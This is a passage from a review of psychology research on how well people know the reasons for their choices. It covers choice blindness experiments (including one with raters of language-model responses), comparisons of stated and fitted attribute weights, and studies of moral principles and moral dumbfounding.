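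In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tested moral opinions with a paper questionnaire that secretly reversed some of the answers people had just given. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants detected between a third and a half of the reversals at the time, and that some defended the opposite of their own stated position on contested issues. These results are harder to dismiss than those with faces, because many people have thought about such issues before. But they don't show that participants had no settled view, because people who misread a question, or think they did, may also argue for the answer they find on the page.

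### Did people miss the swap or keep quiet about it?

Complaining about a swap means telling the experimenter that something is wrong, and perhaps implying that they are cheating. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice swaps without mentioning them. The researchers measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and later asked the participants to identify the swaps.

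In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed each of them the wrong photograph eight times. They reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. After learning about the trick, they looked through all the pairs and correctly picked out 84% of the swaps, including about five in six of those they hadn't mentioned. On average, they wrongly picked out fewer than one pair each.

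Ten participants had not reported any swaps. Nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the photograph in front of them. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", then explained the choice anyway. People who do this are playing along rather than confabulating, because they know they didn't choose the photograph.

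The results were less clear in the second experiment, in which 23 people chose between faces. They reported 60% of the swaps at the time and later identified only 29% of the others. However, they also failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had reported. A memory test can therefore miss many swaps that people noticed, at least with strangers' faces, and the 2005 interviews may have missed some for the same reason.

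Over both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they didn't report. They call their evidence conclusive, which is too strong. Participants' pupils widened whether or not they reported the swap, but other researchers attribute this to mental effort without awareness. A participant who has just learned about the trick may also work out which pictures the computer must have swapped, without having noticed at the time. The computer swapped half of the choices that people had to explain, which gave them more reason for suspicion than the card trick did, so the estimate may not apply to the card trick. The early studies probably counted some people who noticed the swap but said nothing as blind to it, but nobody knows how many.

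### People who rate text written by language models

Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. Wu recruited 50 people online to make 20 such judgments each. After four of these judgments, the next page showed the response the participant had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never pointed out any. One participant had preferred a sensible answer to why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, they praised its "specific and accurate information".

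Two features of this small, single-author study make the 9% hard to interpret. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the response was not the one they had selected, but nine people who never wrote this still described the trick in a questionnaire at the end. Participants' preferences may also have been weak, since they agreed with the existing ratings of the same responses only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

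Wu argues that developers needn't care whether people miss a swap or notice it and say nothing, because the rating is equally corrupt. But the swap happened after people had clicked on their preferred response, and that click was still correct. The experiment therefore gives little reason to distrust the ratings, but good reason to distrust justifications that people write after seeing "their" response again.

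### Does missing a swap show that people lack introspection?

Even if people miss most swaps, they may still know why they choose. To catch a swap, a participant has to remember which face she picked, which is different from knowing what she liked about it. She may choose a face for its friendly eyes and, a few seconds later, mistake another woman with friendly eyes for the one she chose. If she then says she chose the face for its friendly eyes, she is right about her reason.

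She may also have had little preference. Some of Grassi and colleagues' participants described a choice as 50:50, and people reported more swaps when they had been confident in their choice. A person who finds two faces equally attractive can accept either one without contradicting herself. In that case, a missed swap shows that the choice mattered little to her, and she might be able to say so if asked.

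Participants may also accept the swapped photograph because they trust what they see. A participant has watched the experimenter slide the card across the table and is now holding it. What she sees conflicts with her memory of a stranger's face that she saw for two seconds, and it is reasonable for her to believe her eyes. Similarly, someone whose bank statement listed a café she didn't remember visiting would probably assume she had forgotten the visit, and might even work out why she had gone there.

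"Why did you choose her?" is also an unfair question after a swap, because it has no true answer. After an ordinary choice it usually has one, whether or not the person knows it. The experiments show that many people will answer the question after a swap, but not how often people have nothing true to report after an ordinary choice. Johansson and colleagues also deliberately didn't probe awareness as sensitively as Newell and Shanks would require, because they wanted to know what people notice in a relaxed conversation. They had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if the task had been to look for them.

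There is also direct evidence that the original reasons sometimes survive. People praised a woman's smile when the photo they had been given by the swap showed her looking solemn. In the financial experiment, most people who missed a swap kept to their initial preferences. Some of Wu's participants justified the swapped-in response with points that applied only to the one they had chosen. These people could still draw on something from the original choice, but what they remembered may not have caused it.

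The evidence for confabulation is strongest when someone sincerely cites a feature that the option they originally chose didn't have. Such cases show that a healthy person can explain a choice fluently and in detail without knowing its causes. But swapping the options cannot test Nisbett and Wilson's broader claim, which also covered correct explanations.

### What makes people notice

People's chances of detecting a swap vary enormously with the task.

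| Experiment | Options | Detected at the time | Detected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | Faces on cards | 13% | 26% at most |
| Hall and colleagues | Jam | 14% | 33% |
| Hall and colleagues | Tea | 14% | 32% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces on a screen | 60% | 72% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs | 56% | 92% |
| Wu | Language model responses | 9% | Not counted per swap |

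These experiments differ in too many ways for the table to show why detection rates vary. Comparisons within experiments are more useful, and they suggest that people detect more changes when the options are easy to tell apart and when they care about the choice. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment by Somerville and McGowan in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands detected about 85% of the swaps. In another experiment, people answered questions about their own misdeeds, such as cheating in an exam, and detected almost all the changes to their answers. People also detect more changes to opinions they hold strongly. The evidence on personal relevance is mixed, since Sauerland and colleagues found in 2014 that it made no difference.

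Rewards have not helped people detect the swaps. Hall and colleagues promised half of their shoppers a jar or packet of whatever they chose, expecting them to pay closer attention. This made no difference with jam, but with tea these shoppers detected 20% of the swaps, compared with 46% among shoppers who were promised nothing. Perhaps people are reluctant to find fault with a present. Grassi and colleagues offered some participants a better chance of winning a €50 voucher for correct answers, but this had no effect.

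Whether people detect a false answer depends heavily on memory. Petitmengin and colleagues and others have found that detection falls when days pass before people see the false answer, or when they weren't paying attention to begin with. *This is the person you selected* (2014) describes a field study in which researchers secretly changed the person whom pedestrians had identified in a lineup. The change went unreported at first by 68% of the pedestrians, and 40% were still unaware of it when they filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Those who had identified the right person were more likely to say afterwards that they had noticed. A warning can prompt people to check their memory but can't supply a missing one, and Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, found that warnings led people to notice swaps sooner but not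 more often.

Judith would certainly notice if the agent gave her the keys to the dark flat, but she is much less likely to notice that a form she filled in last month now lists "quiet" as her second priority instead of "light".

### When people move toward the swapped answer

A swap can also affect what people choose later. In 2014, Petter Johansson and four co-authors reported that after a swap, people's altered preferences among faces carried over into later choices. In a 2013 study, Hall and colleagues reversed people's answers about politics and found that the reversals shifted how they intended to vote. In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues reported changes in preferences after false feedback. Grassi and colleagues cite studies by Taya and colleagues and by Rieznik and colleagues as evidence against such changes.

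People who believe they chose something may infer that they like it. Grassi and colleagues think it more likely that people see the false answer, change their minds, often knowingly, and later forget what they first chose. Both explanations allow that people had reasons for their first choice.

Suppose a researcher mistakenly tells Judith that she ranked quiet above light, and asks her to rank them again a week later. If she now puts quiet first, the researcher may take the agreement between the two records as a sign that her priorities are stable, when the mistake may have produced it. The mistake may even change what kind of flat she looks for next, so that a false account of her past choices becomes a good prediction of her later ones.

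### Showing people a record of their answer

Interviewers often show a person a summary of her answer and treat her silence as confirmation. That is risky, especially if she had barely thought about the subject or gave the answer long ago. An interviewer who has a recording or the original form should check the summary against it before showing it. The person should also restate her answer in her own words before she sees the summary, because it may influence her memory of what she said.

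The wording of the request matters too. "Why did you say that light matters most?" presupposes that she said it, so she has to contradict the interviewer to correct it. Grassi and colleagues recommend making it as easy to report a mismatch as to let it pass. An interviewer could say that summaries often contain mistakes and ask what is wrong or missing in this one, and the form could leave as much space for corrections as for approval. This should help people who have noticed an error but would rather not mention it. The interviewer should also show the summary the same day if possible, because these changes won't help people who have forgotten what they said.

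If Judith explains or endorses the summary, her reasons do not prove that it is accurate, whether a person or a language model wrote it. The researcher should keep her first answer, unedited, beside anything she says after reading the summary, and record which came first. If the two differ, she may have corrected a mistake or adopted one, and the researcher can only find out which by going back to her first answer.

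## Comparing stated weights with the weights shown in choices

Choice blindness experiments can't show how often people explain their ordinary choices correctly. To find out, researchers have a person choose many times between options with different attributes and ask her how much each attribute counted. They then compare these stated weights with the fitted weights, which a statistical model estimates from her choices.

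### How researchers fit weights

Suppose Judith chooses between pairs of invented flats, each scored from 0 to 1 on rent, commute, light and quiet, with higher scores being better. In one pair, flat A is 0.2 better on light, flat B is 0.2 better on rent, and the other scores are equal. If she takes A, light counts more for her than rent. In another pair, A is again 0.2 better on light, but B is 0.4 better on rent. If she now takes B, light counts less than twice as much as rent. Further choices narrow this range and show how much commute and quiet count. Inventing the flats lets the researcher make some cheap, bright and noisy and others expensive, dark and quiet, so that no two attributes always go together.

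Judith won't be perfectly consistent, especially when two flats are nearly as good as each other. The model therefore predicts only how likely she is to take each one:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The value of a flat to a person is the weighted sum of its scores, and β measures how consistently she chooses the flat with the higher value. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If β is 10, she chooses the better of two flats 73% of the time when their values differ by 0.1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 0.3. A computer searches for the weights and β that make her choices most probable.

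### A worked example

After the last pair, Judith says that her choices depended 50% on light, 20% on rent, 20% on quiet and 10% on commute, but the weights fitted to her choices are different.

| Attribute | Stated weight | Fitted weight | Stated minus average | Fitted minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 20 | 40 | −5 | +15 | −75 |
| Commute | 10 | 10 | −15 | −15 | +225 |
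| Light | 50 | 40 | +25 | +15 | +375 |
| Quiet | 20 | 10 | −5 | −15 | +75 |

To get the correlation, the researcher adds up the products, which gives 600. She then squares the differences from the average and adds up the squares in each column, which gives 900 for both the stated and the fitted weights. The correlation is 600 divided by the square root of 900 × 900, or 0.67. Judith was right that light counted a lot and commute very little, but she missed that rent counted as much as light.

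Stated weights can correlate perfectly with the weights shown in choices and still be wrong. If Judith had stated weights of 28, 22, 28 and 22, her correlation would have been 1.0, even though those weights describe someone who hardly distinguishes between the four attributes. The average gap between the two sets of weights is therefore also useful. It is 10 points for her actual answers and 12 for the hypothetical ones.

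Someone who used a single attribute can easily score 1.0. If Judith always took the brighter flat, her fitted weights are 0, 0, 100 and 0, and she matches them exactly by saying "light, nothing else". If she names the wrong attribute, she scores −0.33. A high average in a study may therefore mean that people know a complicated set of weights, or that many of them followed a simple rule and could name it.

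### Rules that ignore most attributes

A weighted sum may be a poor description of how Judith chooses. She might always take the brighter flat. She might consider only light and quiet and weight them equally. Or she might note which flat is better on each attribute but ignore by how much, so that saving £10 counts the same as saving £200. Psychologists have known for decades that people use such shortcuts, which they call heuristics.

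In early research on insight into one's own judgments, around 1970, psychologists had people make a long series of judgments from several pieces of information, called cues, and say how heavily they had weighted each one. They then compared these stated weights with weights estimated from the judgments by linear regression. Estimating weights this way became known as policy capturing, and Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977) gave it its own heading in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, among the regression approaches they reviewed. Researchers usually concluded that people overstate how many cues they use, spreading their stated weights over several when one or two account for most of their judgments.

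The questions may have caused some of this. Someone who has to rate nine cues may feel awkward writing zero eight times. The analysis also contributed, because it assumed that everyone weighs every cue. According to Morris and colleagues, studies in the 1970s and 1980s that made this assumption probably gave a wrong picture of how much people know about their own choices. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, add that the older methods gave noisy estimates and often required more than 100 judgments, which probably tired people and pushed them towards the shortcuts that the analysis ignored.

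### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris and colleagues allowed for the possibility that people take shortcuts when they choose. In two of their studies, Americans recruited online chose between hypothetical rental homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they chose between real films that differed on attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and afterwards had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. Each of the 100 choices appeared as a table with the attributes in random order, and participants had to wait seven seconds before answering.

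They then reported their weights by rating how much they had cared about each attribute, ticking the attributes they had cared about, and picking the one they had used most. They also read a plain description of each of the three shortcuts and said how well it matched what they had done. The shortcuts can be combined, except that using one attribute rules out treating several as equal, so there were six possible methods, including the full weighted sum.

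The researchers fitted all six methods to each person's choices, with a penalty for the more flexible ones, and estimated how likely the person was to have used each method. Only 40% of participants had used the full weighted sum. The researchers then averaged the fitted weights across the six methods according to these probabilities, and combined the three kinds of report in the same way. A person whose choices followed size alone was therefore scored mostly on whether she had picked size as her single attribute, not on whether she had also given the kitchen a few points. This is fair to people who use shortcuts, but it is more generous than scoring everyone on the ratings. Morris and colleagues report that other ways of analysing the weights gave similar results.

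| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's three weightiest attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Average correlation for observers | 0.63 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| Share who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

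About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. Leaving out people who used only one attribute lowers the averages only a little, so these easy cases don't account for most of the accuracy. The accuracy also doesn't come only from people knowing which attributes they ignored, since the correlations remain fairly high for the attributes that counted most. The correlations are much lower for films, possibly because a film with a good plot often has good dialogue too, which makes it harder for the model, and perhaps for the person, to separate the two.

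People were less accurate about their method. Only 35% to 47% described all of it correctly, though that is well above the one in six expected from guessing. Those who had used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't. Some of the apparent errors may come from the model used to infer the shortcuts. When Morris and colleagues tested it on simulated choosers whose shortcuts they knew, it identified the right ones for more than 80% to 90% of them, so some correct reports would be counted as wrong.

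These results contradict the strong claim that people know almost nothing about why they choose. They also surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. The scientists' average prediction for the share of people who would describe their whole method correctly, 36%, was almost exactly right.

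### What paid observers could work out

The choosers could have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, so Morris and colleagues compared them with 421 observers. The observers saw the same tables, with the same seven-second wait, and answered the same questions. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

The choosers still did better than the observers. Their stated weights explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes, and five times as much for films. They were also 24% to 35% more likely to describe the whole method correctly. This test was much harder than the one Nisbett and Bellows used.

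For homes, though, an outsider who had only watched the choices reached an average of 0.63, well above what the experts had expected of the choosers themselves. Much of what people can say about their weights can also be learned by watching them choose, at least when they have just made 100 similar choices.

The choosers' advantage might still come from memories, such as having hated living in a small flat, rather than from introspection. Morris and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If it did, people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films should have been more accurate, but they weren't. Observers of a similar age, gender and background to the chooser should also have been more accurate than other observers, because they would share more of her assumptions, but they did no better. Neither result is decisive, since knowing that you hate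 small rooms doesn't require much experience of renting, and a stranger of the same age may love them. The researchers accept that they haven't ruled out such explanations. As a better test, they suggest influencing people's choices in a way they couldn't predict, for example with subtle visual cues, and seeing whether they can report the change.

### Who is accurate?

Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues measured many traits, including self-reported insight, attention, reasoning ability and experience with the kind of choice involved. None of them predicted accuracy once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

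The differences between people may be partly noise, because each person's correlation is based on only nine pairs of numbers. The clarity of the questions, the fit of the model and the method a person used also made some difference, but together explained at most about a quarter of the variation. So nobody yet knows how to tell whose reports are accurate without testing each person.

### Conditions that helped

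Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were making their choices, but did not say they would have to report on it. The instruction probably helped some of them, but it may matter less than it seems to. MacCoun gave some of his participants a similar instruction in the 1980s and found no significant improvement.

The list of attributes probably matters more. Participants saw the same nine attributes 100 times, and the answer form listed them again. They never had to work out which influences were relevant, the step at which Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers and insomniacs went wrong. A tenant viewing a real flat gets no such list and might be influenced by things it would leave out, such as the smell of the stairwell or the agent's manner. The study therefore shows that people can say how much each listed attribute counted, but not that they would have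 named the right attributes unprompted. The researchers first asked participants to describe in their own words how they had chosen, which is closer to what an interviewer does, but their published analysis leaves those answers out.

People also reported straight after choosing, with nothing at stake and little reason to hide anything. Morris and colleagues expect reports to be less accurate for choices between people, where someone may not want to know, or admit, that race or looks affected her. They also excluded 16% to 22% of the people they recruited for the three studies of choosers. Those excluded included people who admitted to paying little attention and people who contradicted themselves about which way an attribute had counted, whom an interviewer can't always leave out.

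Finally, making 100 low-stakes choices in a row may have encouraged people to use simple methods that are easy to report. In the home studies, about half the participants relied on one attribute, and it is hard to believe that half of all tenants choose a home that way.

### Less favourable results

Cash and Oppenheimer needed only 14 choices from each person, each between three options with six attributes. Their model estimates how much a person likes each of the five levels of an attribute, such as five commuting times. An attribute's weight is the gap in liking between the person's most and least favourite levels, divided by the sum of the gaps for all attributes. If Judith likes the brightest level of light 3 points more than the darkest, and the gaps for the other attributes add up to 3, the weight of light is 50%. Participants reported their own weights as percentages adding up to 100.

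The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.54 for homes, and about the same when people repeated the task a day or two later with new options. In a second study, 825 people chose between homes, jobs, colleges or romantic partners, and the average correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51. For pop songs, which participants had to judge from descriptions, the average was 0.39. Yet participants were as confident about their weights for songs as for the other choices, averaging around 80 out of 100.

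These numbers look much worse than those of Morris and colleagues, but they measure something else. Morris and colleagues compared each person's nine stated weights with her nine fitted ones. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and tested whether the people who said it had counted a lot were the people whose choices it had affected a lot. Suppose almost every tenant cares most about rent and least about traffic. A tenant who recites what everyone cares about would score well on the first measure and close to zero on the second. The second measure picks up only differences between people, so it is harder to score well on and more relevant to learning what is particular to Judith.

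Fourteen choices also give only a rough estimate of a person's weights. To compensate, the model borrows information from the other participants, which pulls each person's weights towards the average. It never assigned any attribute more than about 70%, so someone who used only one attribute, and said so, would seem to have exaggerated. To estimate how much these problems matter, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated choosers who followed participants' stated weights exactly. Even these simulated choosers reached only 0.59 to 0.65. The real participants were below that in all four domains, but on this measure the difference was statistically significant only for homes.

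In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the same two researchers found a wider gap for schools. Across four studies with seven or eight attributes, such as graduation rates and test scores, the average correlations were between 0.45 and 0.54, compared with 0.69 to 0.79 for the simulated choosers. Parents of teenagers did no better than a mixed group of parents and non-parents. When the researchers added an overall grade for each school, participants relied on it more than they reported. Its fitted weight was 12% to 17%, while its stated weight was 6% to 12%. Participants may have thought of the grade as a summary rather than one of their reasons.

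Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that participants "did not know how much weight they had placed on various school attributes." Their figures support a weaker claim. Choosing by stated weights would have changed 16% to 21% of decisions, so the two sets of weights agreed on about four choices in five. The simulated choosers also made no mistakes, whereas a real person can know her weights and still misread a table or change her mind about a close call. Some of the gap therefore reflects careless choosing rather than poor self-knowledge.

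In their home study, which people did twice, stated weights predicted later choices nearly as well as fitted weights did. Weights fitted to a person's 14 choices in the first session predicted 84% of the choices in the second, and stated weights from the first session predicted 82%, where guessing would get a third right. Stated weights were also steadier, with an average correlation between sessions of 0.76, compared with 0.47 for fitted weights. However, the predictions from stated weights still used the person's choices to work out which level of each attribute she preferred.

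It is less clear whether such knowledge makes people happier with their choices. In the song study, 40% of participants most enjoyed the song they had picked from its description, and people who knew their weights better weren't significantly more likely to be among them. When people with better knowledge picked badly, they lost slightly less enjoyment, but the relationship was weak and came from an analysis the researchers hadn't fully planned.

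The least favourable result comes from an undergraduate thesis on food. In *What You Bring to the Table*, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods with nine attributes and rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the attribute that had counted most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. This is weak evidence, because Farber collected about a quarter as many choices from each person as Morris and colleagues needed to measure nine weights, and he couldn't identify any systematic strategy for 54% of his participants. His estimates of each person's top attribute may therefore be too unreliable to test their rankings against.

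### Asking for weights

Someone who wants to know how much each attribute counted for Judith can borrow from the way Morris and colleagues asked. It is better to ask first whether one attribute decided her choices, then which attributes she ignored, and only then to have her divide 100 points among the rest. A person who used only one attribute will find it hard to say so on a page of rating scales. The questions should also be about the choices she has just made, not about importance in general.

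The list of attributes needs as much care as the scales, since Judith can't give points to an attribute that isn't on it. An interviewer can include the attributes people mention in their own words and those an observer would suspect from their choices, and leave a blank line for anything else.

If there is time, the interviewer can check a person's stated weights against a short series of invented choices. A hundred choices of the kind Morris and colleagues used take at least twelve minutes, and the interviewer can learn something about one person from them. Fourteen are enough to learn something about a group, but if Judith's stated and fitted weights disagree after fourteen, the model may be wrong about her. The interviewer can show her two or three of the choices that don't fit her account and ask what happened, though she may now explain them to suit what she has already said.

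## Asking for the principles behind moral judgments

Morris and colleagues found that people can often say how much each attribute counted when they chose between homes or films. It is less clear that they can do the same for choices they regard as moral. When researchers secretly reversed people's answers to a moral questionnaire, some then defended the opposite of their original view, so a fluent moral argument does not show that the speaker knows what led to their judgment.

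Suppose Judith's landlord sends her £200 too much when he refunds her deposit, and she keeps it without telling him. She would never have forged a cleaning receipt to get the same £200. If a friend asks what the difference is, she says that she didn't do anything and that the landlord made the mistake. She is relying on the principle that causing harm by acting is worse than causing the same harm by failing to act. Judith can state that principle, but people can't state every principle their judgments follow.

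### Three principles and how often people could state them

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested Judith's principle, which they called the action principle, and two others. The intention principle is that harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. The contact principle is that harming someone by touching them is worse than harming them without touching them.

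Before asking whether a person knows the principle behind her judgments, a researcher has to show that her judgments follow it. Cushman and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of stories that differed in one respect. In one story, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into its path, which slows it and saves the five. Each of the other stories changes one thing. Jeff lets the man fall by not pulling a lever that would have kept him on the bridge. Frank pushes the man off by hand. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, knowing that this will also drop the man in front of it.

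On a website, 332 people rated these and other stories on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), with 4 meaning permissible. The stories formed 18 pairs, six for each principle, and in 17 of them the average ratings differed significantly in the expected direction. People rated Evan's act 0.7 points worse than Jeff's failure to act and 0.5 points worse than Dennis's act. They rated Frank's push 1.1 points worse than Evan's use of the lever.

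Participants then explained their judgments of up to five pairs that they had rated in line with one of the principles. They saw the two stories side by side, with a reminder of which one they had judged more permissible. These are good conditions for remembering, of the kind Newell and Shanks recommend. Cushman and colleagues sorted 526 usable explanations into categories that could overlap.

| Type of explanation | Action | Intention | Contact |
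|---|---|---|---|
| Named a difference that could account for the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a reason that did not fit the ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference between the stories | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Claimed a mistake, or relied on facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

The percentages are of explanations rather than people, because one person could explain several pairs. Nearly all the adequate explanations (95%) used the principle that the pair tested. People could usually state the action principle but could rarely state the intention principle, even with both stories in front of them.

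With the contact principle, many people could identify what had influenced their judgments but didn't endorse it. One participant guessed that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, and said this view "is hard to justify now". Cushman and colleagues think that such people judged by intuition, worked out the principle only when they had to explain themselves, and then rejected it as morally irrelevant.

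Some of the failures to state the intention principle may be weak evidence about self-knowledge. The average difference in ratings was 0.3 points or less in four of the principle's six pairs, so some people probably rated a pair in the expected direction by chance and had no principle to report. Cushman and colleagues controlled for the size of the difference in each pair and found that people's explanations still varied with the principle, but they could not tell which individuals had followed the intention principle.

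The way the questions were asked may also have contributed, because participants rated the stories one at a time but explained them side by side. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 people in which judgments of similar dilemmas sometimes reversed depending on whether people saw them separately or together. People who rated the actions separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one person indirectly to save a few, but the order reversed when they saw both actions together. Someone who denies any moral difference between Evan and Dennis may therefore be telling the truth about how she sees them now, even though she saw them differently when she rated them.

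The intention principle, which philosophers call the principle of double effect, is widespread. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) collected a large set of online responses to dilemmas about it. People's judgments fitted the principle and varied little with gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion. An interviewer can therefore expect the principle to affect judgments much more often than people mention it.

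Cushman and Young (2011) present evidence that the distinctions between acting and not acting, and between means and side effects, affect moral judgment through the way people represent events in general, rather than through rules specific to morality. If so, a person who condemns Evan may have no moral rule to remember. But the same account covers the action principle, which most people could state, so it can't explain on its own why fewer people could state the principle about means and side effects.

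The 81% also doesn't show that people consulted the action principle while judging. Judith may have thought of "I didn't do anything" only when her friend asked. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it.

### When people say they have no reason

People sometimes keep a moral judgment while admitting they can't defend it. In an unpublished study from 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues interviewed 31 students about several stories, including one in which a brother and sister, both at college, sleep together once on holiday. The siblings use two forms of contraception, keep the night secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20% of the students said this was OK. The interviewer then challenged the others' reasons, pointing out for instance that no harm had been done, but by the end only 32%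 said it was OK. Haidt wrote that many people eventually say something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". He called this moral dumbfounding, and argued that people judge by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

Cushman and colleagues noticed a gap in this argument. The students' judgments required no principle more complicated than "it is wrong for a brother and sister to have sex", which they could easily state. They could be unable to defend that principle and still know that they had used it.

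Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that the students did have reasons, which the interviewers had dismissed. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 25 for the claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences.

They then interviewed 28 other students in much the same way as Haidt had, and 21 disapproved of what the siblings did. These 21 gave an average of about two reasons each before the interviewer argued that no harm had occurred or would occur, and 0.28 afterwards. Nobody changed their judgment, and 15 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still expected bad consequences, so the interview had hardly changed their beliefs even though they now gave fewer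 reasons. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most of the students said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who believed that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone, but who still condemned the siblings. Of 53 students, 14 held both beliefs, and 4 of these disapproved of what the siblings did. In follow-up interviews, one of the four changed her judgment, one gave up her general principle, and one explained that he had only meant that society disapproves, which left one dumbfounded student. The philosophers Kronqvist and Elgabsi also fault the story itself, arguing that it puts people in such an abstract and unfamiliar position regarding family relations that they are "conceptually confounded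 rather than dumbfounded".

Cillian McHugh and his colleagues argue that moral dumbfounding is real, but much less common than Haidt's figures suggest. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), they report that when they repeated the interviews, people admitted having no reason at a rate of 17%. In two computer versions, the rates were 20% and 16%.

In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues also objected to Royzman's method of counting, because agreeing with a reason does not show that the reason produced the judgment. Suppose Pat turns down a swim because getting dry afterwards is too much effort. His friend adds that the beach will be crowded anyway, and Pat says "Exactly!", although the crowd was not why he said no.

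McHugh and colleagues ran three studies, with 110, 111 and 502 people, and in each about 18% chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason." When the researchers excluded everyone who had endorsed either of the reasons proposed by Royzman and colleagues, few cases of dumbfounding remained, with 9 among the 84 people left in the largest study. But in every study, more than half of the people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour had also endorsed one of these reasons for condemning it, so endorsing a reason was a poor guide to what people based their judgments on. When the researchers excluded only those who had both endorsed a reason and given it in their own words, 52 of the remaining 294 people in the largest study (18%) were dumbfounded.

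That count is probably too high. People may leave a reason out of a text box because it seems too obvious to write down. They also chose "I can't think of a reason" after reading a series of counterarguments, and Royzman's students, when given a counterargument, gave up reasons they still believed. McHugh and colleagues also tested whether people applied the idea of harm consistently by asking about boxing and contact sports, and only one person in 111 did. But someone can consistently worry about harm between siblings without worrying about harm between boxers.

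An interviewer has only weak evidence that a person lacks a reason if she can't give one when questioned, or that she used a reason if she agrees with it once it is suggested. According to a passage quoted in *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Bjorklund reported in 2008 that occupying people's conscious mental workspace made dumbfounding more common without changing their judgments. A tired or distracted person may therefore give fewer reasons for a judgment she would make anyway.

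### Do the findings on consumer choice carry over?

The obvious test would be to compare stated and fitted weights for moral choices, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans, asking them to choose which patient in each pair should receive a donated kidney and to explain their choices. But the researchers fitted no weights, so they couldn't check the explanations.

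The interviews suggest that moral weights would be hard to fit. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. For example, someone might count age only against patients over 70. Some participants ignored features to simplify the choice, and four changed their opinions during the interview. A weighted sum with fixed weights would describe these people badly, so a mismatch between the fitted weights and their reports could come from the model's poor fit.

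Two other studies suggest how to test people's reports of their moral principles. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), people made choices that affected other participants' payments, and their answers to hypothetical dilemmas four or five years earlier significantly predicted these choices. Hypothetical dilemmas therefore tell researchers something about choices with real stakes, though the predictions may be rough. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) is closer to the comparison that is missing. In five experiments with 2,191 people, it compared how much people said they wanted different outcomes with the preferences shown in their choices, both where people want to seem generous and where their self-image is not at stake. The same design could be used to test reports of moral principles.

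Meanwhile, anyone using consumer studies as a guide should allow for three differences.

A moral choice doesn't come with a list of attributes. When Judith kept the £200, she might have considered the landlord's wealth, her overdraft, the fact that the mistake was his and the chance that he would notice. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) discusses evidence that people may not think of all the values that matter to them when they make any one judgment, especially if they don't expect to have to justify it. An open question will therefore tend to produce a short report that omits considerations people find hard to put into words, such as whether a harm was a means or a side effect. Offering a list will tend to produce the opposite error, because people agree with reasons that played no part in their judgment.

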